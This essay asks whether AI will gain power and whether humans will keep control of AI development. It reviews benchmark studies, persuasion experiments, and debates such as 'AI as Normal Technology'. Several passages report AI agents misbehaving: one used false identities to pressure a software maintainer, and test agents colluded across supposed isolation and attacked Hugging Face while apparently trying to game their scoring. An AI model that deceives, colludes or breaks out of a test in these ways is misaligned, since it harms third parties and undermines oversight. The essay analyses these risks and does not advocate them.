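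Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 82 percent of the time. So modest improvements in control could turn a robot that does housework poorly into one that does it fairly well, and robots may well have improved a good deal since 2025.

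### A language model with arms

The program that won the contest descended from a model trained on text and pictures from the internet. Google DeepMind had tested this approach in 2023 with RT-2, which it built by training such a model further on recordings of robots. When told to pick up an extinct animal, RT-2 reached for a toy dinosaur. By the researchers' own count, it succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations new to the robot, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot data. But they also reported that the internet training hadn't given the robot any new movements, only the ability to apply the motions in its recordings to new objects and instructions.

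RT-2 is hard to reconcile with the view that concepts have to be built up from movement. The model had learned about dinosaurs before it controlled a robot arm, and that knowledge was useful as soon as it began controlling one. RT-2 fits the views of Brooks and Dreyfus better, because it had to learn how to move from records of movement.

The claim that nothing can be intelligent without a body is therefore wrong, at least if intelligence includes solving research problems and mastering unfamiliar games. The weaker claims that bodies helped make human intelligence what it is and that having a body is useful still stand. A body may even be necessary for skilled movement, although a simulated one might be enough. Critics can therefore still argue that a machine without experience of a real or simulated body would fall short of superintelligence, if handling the physical world counts as a cognitive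 skill.

To help decide how much a body adds to thinking, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on a robot's experience and the other on an equal amount of video, and ask both to predict from a written description whether a stack of plates will fall. If the copy trained on a robot's experience did clearly better, critics would have evidence that acting improves understanding as well as dexterity. If the two did equally well, a superintelligence might need robots only as tools.

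## How well AI systems handle people, and whether that gives them power

Understanding people, influencing them in a conversation and gaining their lasting trust are separate achievements, and somebody can manage one without the others. A newly qualified teacher may get full marks in a child psychology exam, and at her first parents' evening she may persuade a reluctant father to let his daughter go on the school trip. The town will still take years to trust her to run the school.

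Arguments about superintelligence often fail to distinguish skill at handling people from power over them. Yudkowsky's point that charisma comes from the brain is about skill, while Bostrom lists social manipulation as a superpower that is supposed to help an AI take over the world. AI systems now do well on many tests of social understanding, and in text they beat experts at changing strangers' minds. There is much less evidence that these skills give them authority over anybody.

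### Where will Sally look?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In the best-known test of it, children are told that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and that Anne then moves it to a box. They are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Young children often say the box, because that is where the marble is. To give the correct answer, the basket, they have to separate what Sally believes from what they know.

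Language models have long been able to answer this question, but the story is so famous that a model could have learned the answer without being able to reason about beliefs. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details in such stories, for example by making a container transparent, and an early OpenAI model began to fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports a finding that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world, which a model trained only on text has never seen, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs.

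In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case newer models had trained on his. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without its step-by-step reasoning, Anthropic's Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. Claude got half the available points with its reasoning off, while with reasoning on it got full marks on ten of the fourteen altered questions and nothing on the other four.

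Every model got one of the new stories wrong. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But someone who pictures the room will probably expect Adu to notice the flower as he walks in.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones on theory-of-mind tasks, and extra reasoning effort could make them worse. One might have expected reasoning to be especially useful for thinking about other people, since Kim, Lai and colleagues compared it to a conversation. The reasoning models tended to compare the answer options with each other instead of deducing what a character believed. De Haan and colleagues often let models answer in their own words, which may partly explain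 why their results differed.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent tests, gave 22 models more than 8,000 items across 46 kinds of task. The best models scored above 80 percent, and on the older kinds of task most questions had become easy. But on questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was only about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Scores below chance suggest a systematic mistake, such as describing what is in the scene instead of what the character can see from where she stands. The models had to answer at once with a single letter, and they might have done better if they could have worked through the problem.

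*CoMMET* (2026), a similar set of tests, also found that models scored nearly perfectly on simple tasks but much lower when they had to explain why a character thought or acted as he did.

### Seating the guests

If models understand relationships better than rooms, a task that involves both should expose the difference. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S3IT*, asked models to seat guests at a meal in a simulated house. The guests came from an invented town of 59 people in 11 families. One might want to sit near the air conditioner, next to a classmate and away from her boss. The model had to:

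1. ask each guest what he or she wanted;
2. explore the house by choosing viewpoints, and work out what was near each chair;
3. propose a seating plan, check it against everybody's wishes and revise it.

The table compares people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models, on ten of these problems. The scores are out of 100.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes about the room | 90.6 | 36.3 |
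| Wishes about company | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Keeping enemies apart | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Overall | 84.7 | 41.4 |

Sun and colleagues then gave three models a correct description of the room, so they no longer had to work it out from pictures. On the full set of 70 problems, this raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 43.1 to 79.8 and Gemini's from 47.8 to 74.8. Most of the gap therefore came from difficulty interpreting the pictures rather than from social reasoning.

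The human scores are only a rough guide because they come from three people, who needed an average of 165 minutes each. The guests were also language models that stated their wishes when asked. A guest at a real wedding may not mention that he hasn't spoken to his brother for years.

These results give some support to critics who think intelligence needs a body, because they show how much ordinary social skill depends on noticing who can see what and who is sitting near whom. But the models needed only an accurate description of the room, which a better vision system could supply.

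### Creating a belief, and sharing one

It is easier to predict where Sally will look than to get her to look in the wrong place. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The models could move people and objects but couldn't persuade anyone by talking to them. A good plan would be to let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him away, and then move her. The researchers also asked each model questions about a finished story in which the goal had been achieved. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

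| Model | Answered every question about the story | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Four of the models score almost equally well in the first column but very differently in the second, so question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to what a model can do with its understanding. Forty people attempted the same tasks by dragging figures around a screen. They did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worse than GPT-5, but their results varied less between settings, such as a hotel or a wedding reception. GPT-5 may therefore depend more on how a story is worded. The characters in this experiment went wherever the model sent them, whereas a real person might ask why they had to leave.

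Cooperating with somebody also requires keeping track of what they know. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with a word game in which a model plays with a copy of itself. Each player has a profession, both see the same four words, and they must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one player might be a baker and the other a chemist, with the words "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house".

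- If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is the natural choice because it suits both.
- If only the baker knows, she should choose "molecule". The chemist has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "house".

Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word one time in sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time in the first two situations, but had trouble when neither player had been given the other's profession, unless it was prompted to consider what information its partner had. Most of the other thirteen models, many of them small, succeeded only about 20 to 30 percent of the time when one player had more information than the other. The better-informed player often chose as if its partner had the same information.

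Gemini 3.1 Pro's success should be discounted somewhat. The model also wrote the game's scenarios, so its idea of a neutral word probably matched the answer key. It was also coordinating with an exact copy of itself, which is easier than coordinating with a stranger.

### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

The evidence on how well language models understand emotions is mixed. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 2025 finding by Katja Schlegel and colleagues that leading models outperformed people on five tests of emotional intelligence. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above typical human levels on a test of predicting what somebody would feel in a given situation. But models fell short of the average person on another test, EmoBench, according to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*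 (2025), a survey of the field.

Recognising a feeling is also different from responding to it well. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on both, in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, GPT-5 got 63 percent on the questions with right answers, just behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but came last of the nine in open conversation. In one scenario, a woman has cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, named the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed solutions.

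Lv and colleagues ranked the conversations by Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the usual version, a player rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

GPT-5's rating in Chinese was 825 and Doubao's was 1,252, so GPT-5 should have won about 8 percent of their comparisons. It won about 35 percent, excluding draws. The ranking may well be right, but the gap between the two ratings seems too large.

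Every model was worse at recognising hidden emotions than obvious ones, and none got more than 38.3 percent of the hidden ones right in English. In one item, a senior colleague calls a junior employee's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the employee replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that he felt aggrieved, but the correct answer in the key is aversion or dissatisfaction. Many people would probably have chosen "aggrieved" too, so some of the low scores may be due more to the key than to the models.

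All of these tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and their scores are likely to go out of date quickly. The unevenness across skills may last longer, because a model can get better at naming feelings without getting better at comforting people.

### Fourteen minutes of argument

The best evidence on influence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

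| Persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their average rose by about a point, which could have been chance. No individual in any group had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

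The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short replies at a human pace, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37, and across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. Whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

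The AI made roughly eight times as many checkable claims per conversation as the coached debaters, which isn't what people usually mean by charisma. Even so, it can match champion debaters at their own speed, which takes considerable skill. Its lead might shrink in spoken conversation, because listeners can't take in 294 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text and leave open whether people would do better face to face.

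In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to donate to Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because participants gave up real money, but they might be more careful with £100 than with £1.

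Most of the effect on opinions disappeared. In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, in most cases about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about the charity got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they did with it. Hackenburg and colleagues registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Still, wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result, since it weakens their main finding.

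The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get somebody to listen for 14 minutes, and may be competing with a sister or family doctor whom the listener has trusted for years. The experiments show that AI is very good at winning short arguments with people who have agreed to them, but to run a country, an AI would need people to keep following its instructions after the conversation ended.

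### Why physicists don't run the world

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that people exaggerate how much power intelligence brings. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, which he published in May 2026, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Then Donald Trump is the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person ever.
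2. Suppose instead that intelligence is skill with abstract ideas. Then the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since physicists don't run the world.
3. Power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate.
4. Companies are training AI to be good at valuable tasks such as programming, which isn't closely related to power.
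5. So automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, and no single AI will outthink the world.

Step 1 is a fair objection to a common slogan, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's more careful definition, which would count an office such as the presidency as part of the environment, not the agent. To compare Stalin with a physicist, we would have to imagine both starting from the same position. Stalin might still do better at politics but would do worse at physics.

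The obvious reply to step 2 is that intelligence can be important even if other traits matter too. Suppose that power depends equally on intelligence, charm, ambition and luck, and that these are unrelated to each other. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.8 standard deviations above average in power, but we would expect their intelligence to be only 2.4 standard deviations above average. That is cleverer than about 99 percent of people, but thousands of people in the same million would be cleverer. So even if intelligence mattered as much as each of the other traits, we should expect physicists to be cleverer than presidents.

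This reply also helps explain why a machine could be different. A human politician has whatever mix of traits he was born with or developed, while engineers might build a system that has all of them. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but he argues that training a system to write software doesn't automatically supply them.

Another reply starts from Patel's own point that intelligence helps groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a country with many people like him could build an empire. A reader of Patel's post answered that an AI is more like the country than like Trevithick, because one system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Unlike people, these copies might not have to persuade one another to cooperate.

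This is a good answer to the idea that an AI would be as isolated as a lone genius, but it doesn't remove Patel's point about legitimacy. Ten thousand brilliant strangers who arrive in a town can't order its police to arrest anybody. The copies could do a great deal without permission, by earning money or breaking into computers, but they would still depend on people for anything that required a signature, a vote or a password.

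Deception can sometimes overcome such obstacles. In a UK AI Security Institute trial reported in August 2026, an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how often the trick would work, and an agent that can approach ten thousand maintainers needs only one to give in. But the more often people encounter such tricks, the less they will trust strangers online, and that distrust would hinder honest AI systems too.

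An AI could also gain authority without deceiving anyone, if people gave it some. A company might let a system approve small loans, find that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and then let it approve large ones. After ten years, nobody at the company may remember how to judge a loan. Patel's argument fits this case well, since the system's power comes from trust, but anyone worried about where the process leads will find little reassurance in it.

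### What a relationship needs

Many people already have something like a relationship with an AI. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of technology, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos did.

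Longer use may be less helpful. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent the most time with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. The researchers assigned the kinds of conversation but let people choose how long to talk, so it isn't clear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

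These attachments are real in that losing the companion hurts. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic conversation in February 2023, many users grieved as if someone had died or become a stranger. The users who demanded the return of GPT-4o felt something similar.

Experiments that change only whether a message is labelled as coming from a person or an AI suggest that many people think a relationship requires more than behaviour they respond to. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that the same message had less effect when people believed it came from an AI. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same preference for replies labelled as human in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Some people chose to wait for a human reply when they could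 have had an AI's at once. The words were equally good, so the participants must have wanted something besides words, perhaps to know that somebody had spent time on them.

Their preference has a reasonable basis, though prejudice against machines might also explain it, and people who grow up with AI companions may not share it. If I forget a friend's birthday, she may be hurt, and her forgiveness matters to me partly because she has to get over that hurt. A companion that can't be hurt has nothing to get over. Even a perfect score on a test of emotional understanding wouldn't show whether an AI can suffer, because that is a question about consciousness.

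Authority seems to require less than friendship does. A bank has no feelings, yet people trust it with their savings for decades because a court can make it pay for its mistakes, it keeps records, and it will probably still exist next year. An AI could in principle occupy a similar position without having an inner life, if the law made somebody answer for what it did. People who say that a machine could never hold power because it can't truly care about anybody are applying a stricter standard to machines than to banks.

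Current AI companions are harder to trust over many years because the company that runs them can change or withdraw them overnight, for example to reduce costs. A husband may also change or leave, but no third party can rewrite his personality. The company's control over the companion also gives it most of the companion's influence over users. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded after a single conversation, but a companion could renew them in someone who talks to it every evening. Nobody has yet shown that the effects last or grow under those conditions. If they do, the company will be able to decide what millions of people hear from a companion they trust.

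## Will people keep building and shaping AI systems?

When a company changes an AI companion overnight, managers chose the change and engineers made it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, and Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, think that talk of superintelligence hides these people and makes their decisions look like the machine's own. In their view, people make AI, own it and should answer for what it does. Others reply that this is true only for now, because machines can take over the work one part at a time.

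### Translators and bulldozers

Lanier's main example in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) is machine translation. Lanier writes that researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact program that could translate using little more than two dictionaries, but failed to find one. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by collecting a huge number of existing human translations and matching new documents to them phrase by phrase. Because slang and news change every day, companies had to keep gathering fresh examples from millions of translators, without paying or telling them. Translators' earnings fell, even though the service couldn't run without their work. Lanier compares this to a religion in which people build pyramids for a god and the priests benefit.

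This describes the phrase-matching systems of 2014 better than today's language models, which can translate a sentence unlike any that a translator has published. Today's models also learned from human writing, but that doesn't mean people will keep shaping them.

Lanier also makes a practical argument against treating AI as an alien intelligence. He told UnHerd that doing so "reduces our choices", and he proposed thinking of AI as a form of collaboration among the people whose work went into it. His older objection to an intelligence explosion is less convincing today. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, pointed out that somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and he saw no evidence that people could. Nobody has written such software line by line, but engineers have trained models that write programs. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026)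 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software in May.

Carrico cares most about responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, he imagines a bulldozer swerving into a crowded street after its driver has passed out. The bulldozer is very dangerous, but crediting it with a mind would not help anyone understand the danger better. He says the same of the trading programs that some people blamed for the 2008 financial crash, for which he blames bankers, auditors and regulators. He wants the people who design, fund and operate autonomous weapons to answer for what the weapons do.

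This is good advice about blame. If a bank's software refuses loans to a whole neighbourhood, "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. But Carrico's bulldozer is a poor guide to how some recent systems behave. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. People at OpenAI built the agents and set up the test, so they are responsible for the attack. But they had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and anyone who wanted to prevent another attack would have to ask what the agents were trying to achieve.

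Carrico's second argument, in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), is that progress is always progress towards some end, and people disagree about ends. Training to become a better athlete takes time that a person could have spent on something else, so whether it "enhances" her depends on what she wants. When futurists call a development inevitable, they skip the argument about whether anybody should want it. Carrico adds that faster chips alone will no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would. The Singularity Institute also thought this, which shows that one can reject forecasts based on chips and still expect superintelligence.

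### Could people choose a different kind of AI?

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to leading AI companies' goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people. They think this goal concentrates power even if nobody intends it to. If engineers measure success by what a machine can do alone, then spending more on the machine and involving fewer people both count as progress. Their example is GPT-3, an early large language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, so the investment came to nearly $7 million per employee.

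Siddarth and colleagues also use economic history to show that new jobs don't appear automatically when machines take over old ones. Technology removes some tasks from workers and creates others. In the United States, the two effects on workers' share of income roughly cancelled out for about four decades after 1947. Since then, machines have taken over tasks faster, and new tasks have appeared more slowly. They attribute much of the change to what engineers and investors chose to build, so they think different choices would give people more to do.

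They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as one model for a better approach. Computers were already better than people at this task, and medical researchers can use the results. But AlphaFold's maker, DeepMind, is one of the three companies whose goals they criticise, so pursuing general intelligence evidently doesn't prevent a company from building useful tools. They also called the pursuit "unproductive". That is harder to maintain now that the resulting systems solve research-level mathematics problems, though this isn't the widely shared prosperity they had in mind.

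In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan argues that superintelligence seems inevitable because powerful people have made it seem so. Investors put money into companies that promise it, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to regulate a national champion. Other approaches then lack money and staff, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it was. He points to existing alternatives, such as Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre, which treats data as a resource that a community controls together, and unions that have bargained for the right to audit software that manages their members.

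O'Sullivan is right that AI results from choices, but an outcome can depend on choices and still be hard for any one person to avoid. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to drive, but no single driver could have prevented it by staying home. Many companies and governments would have to act together to change the direction of AI. O'Sullivan also says that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that human-level AI is coming. The answer is worth knowing, but it doesn't tell us whether the belief is true, because people can benefit from true beliefs as well as false ones.

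### Normal technology and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a detailed case that people will stay in charge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too. They also accept that AI will probably go on becoming more capable indefinitely. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

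1. AI changes the world mainly when people put it to use, not when a laboratory invents a better method.
2. Putting it to use takes new products, new habits and reorganised workplaces. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained from it only once they redesigned their factories around production lines.
3. Where mistakes are costly, learning is slow. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to make each stage safe before they could gather much experience on real roads.
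4. So the effects of AI will take decades to arrive, and institutions will have time to adapt.
5. Badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. As machines take over other tasks, more and more human jobs will therefore consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that an AI increased charitable donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This doesn't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, and Hackenburg's participants had only £1 to lose. But the result makes a limit on AI persuasion look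 less likely.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a program to predict blood poisoning has to hold long meetings, make an official decision and train its doctors. But in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The reply also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It therefore attributes the two decades that self-driving cars needed to how inefficiently AI learned, and suggests that later systems may learn faster.

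The AI Futures Project considers AI companies the most important users of AI, because they are good at using it, face little regulation, and can give their newest model to their own researchers the day it is ready. The group expects AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Another reply to them, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this would not make AI a normal technology.

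The attack on Hugging Face counts against step 1 because it happened during a test, not through a customer's use of a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security practice, such as giving each agent access only to what its task required, would have prevented it. They may be right, but they would then be conceding that development can be dangerous before anyone adopts the result, and slow adoption does not protect against that danger.

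In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to the article, *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the year-on-year growth that earlier technologies brought. Which forecast proves right therefore depends a good deal on how much of the research people continue to do.

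### One job after another

The case that people will lose their place in making AI can be put like this:

1. People contribute to AI by doing a number of separate jobs.
2. Once a machine can do one of these jobs as well as a person, and faster or more cheaply, a company that keeps people in the job falls behind its competitors.
3. So companies hand over each job when a machine is ready for it.
4. People move to the jobs that remain, but steps 2 and 3 apply to those as well.
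5. So in the end, making AI requires no people.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute step 4, because they expect people to take up tasks that don't exist yet, as people did after the Industrial Revolution. But a machine might learn the new tasks first. Step 2 is more doubtful, because it depends on performance being all that matters in every job. That is true of labelling photographs but not of sitting on a jury. A defendant has a right to be judged by fellow citizens, which a more accurate machine wouldn't provide. A law can also keep people in a job without putting any one company at a disadvantage, as long as it applies to all companies.

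People supply data and labour, do research, set goals, and can stop the work. The argument therefore has to be tested separately on each of these kinds of involvement.

### Supplying data and labour

According to O'Sullivan, hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Companies also pay professionals to write and grade examples. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for this work, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 specialists and paid out over $1.5 million a day.

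The demand for specialists fits both sides of the argument. AI companies still need people, but those people must know more than before, because the models have already learned much of what untrained workers could teach them. A system can also learn without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did, when a computer can check its answers. It is harder for a computer to check whether a reply has comforted a grieving person, so companies are likely to need human judges longer for that kind of task.

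Lanier wants companies to pay people for the data they provide. According to TechCentral.ie, he thinks that looking inside the "black box" and finding people's work there would also make faults such as false statements easier to fix. Finding that work may be hard when one answer depends slightly on millions of documents. Payment would give people an income, and bargaining power for as long as companies needed new data. Translators who withheld their work in 2014 could have damaged a translation service, but writers who went on strike today couldn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

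### Doing the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise the work.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Because those models are related to Claude, their ratings may overstate its contribution. If the ratings were equally inflated in both months, the rise would still be real, but outsiders can't easily check whether they were.

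OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

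*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more independent test. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result suggests that machines can take over the programming in a research project well before they can judge its findings.

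### Waiting for the people

How much does it matter if people keep a small part of the research? The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's sped-up researchers, who still had to wait for their experiments, and computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. If a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

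The table assumes that the machines' part runs 100 times faster.

| Share of the work at human speed | Speed-up of the whole | Share of the remaining time spent on the human part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 99% |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 5% | 16.8 times | 84% |
| 1% | 50 times | 50% |
| None | 100 times | None |

If people keep 10 percent of the work, the whole cannot run more than ten times faster, however fast the machines become. So a small human role can greatly slow an intelligence explosion. By the same reasoning, if the 26 percent of research that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go only about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74).

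That last figure doesn't estimate how much Claude has sped up Anthropic. Anthropic's models classified 26 percent of the work as led by Claude, but that work may not take up 26 percent of the time. It still needs computing time and supervision, and Claude also helps with much of the other 74 percent. The formula assumes that one stage waits for another, but research teams do many things at once and can move people to wherever the delay is. They may also use the time they save to run more experiments instead of finishing sooner. If everybody is waiting for chips, faster thinking won't help much. The formula does show why the slowest part matters more as everything else speeds up.

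It also shows how much time a company can save by removing that part. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, 10 of which go to human review. If machines do the rest 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, and 10 of them are still human review. Without the reviewers, it would take about a day. Review is now the main limit on speed, so the company is most tempted to remove the reviewers when they are the only people left. If each generation of AI takes over part of the remaining human work, the limit on speed rises each time, which is the kind of feedback the AI Futures Project expects.

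A company can also keep its reviewers and give them less time. If a reviewer who used to spend an hour on each result has a hundred times as many to check, she has 36 seconds for each. This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor reject having a person approve every decision, since that person becomes a "rubber stamp". They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. The reviewer could instead spend her full hour on one result in a hundred. This works well for finding common mistakes, but a rare mistake that does great harm would probably be among the ninety-nine results she didn't check.

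### Setting the goals

OpenAI wrote of its research intern that "people still set our research priorities". But people could gradually hand this over to AI, as a company might do with its loan decisions. An executive who keeps getting good advice from an AI may end up funding whatever it recommends, even though she still officially sets the priorities.

Lanier saw an early form of this in Americans who borrow money they don't need so that credit-scoring software will rate them well, and who make themselves stupid so that the software can seem smart. He added that a company can't easily tell whether customers already liked what its system recommends or came to like it because the system recommended it. If the system partly shapes what people want, it isn't simply following their wishes when it satisfies them.

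Setting a goal also doesn't guarantee that a machine will pursue it the way its makers intended. OpenAI wanted its agents to do well in a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked a real company. People who write instructions for contractors have the same problem on a smaller scale, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks to become a large part of human work.

Unlike labelling, goal-setting isn't a job that a machine can take over just by being better at it. An AI may know better than I do which career would suit me, but if it makes the decision, I haven't chosen my career. People can still give up this role, and companies may press them to.

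It also matters which people set the goals. Siddarth and colleagues fear a future in which a small group of engineers decides for everybody else. People would still be fully involved, but nearly all of them would have no influence.

### Being able to stop

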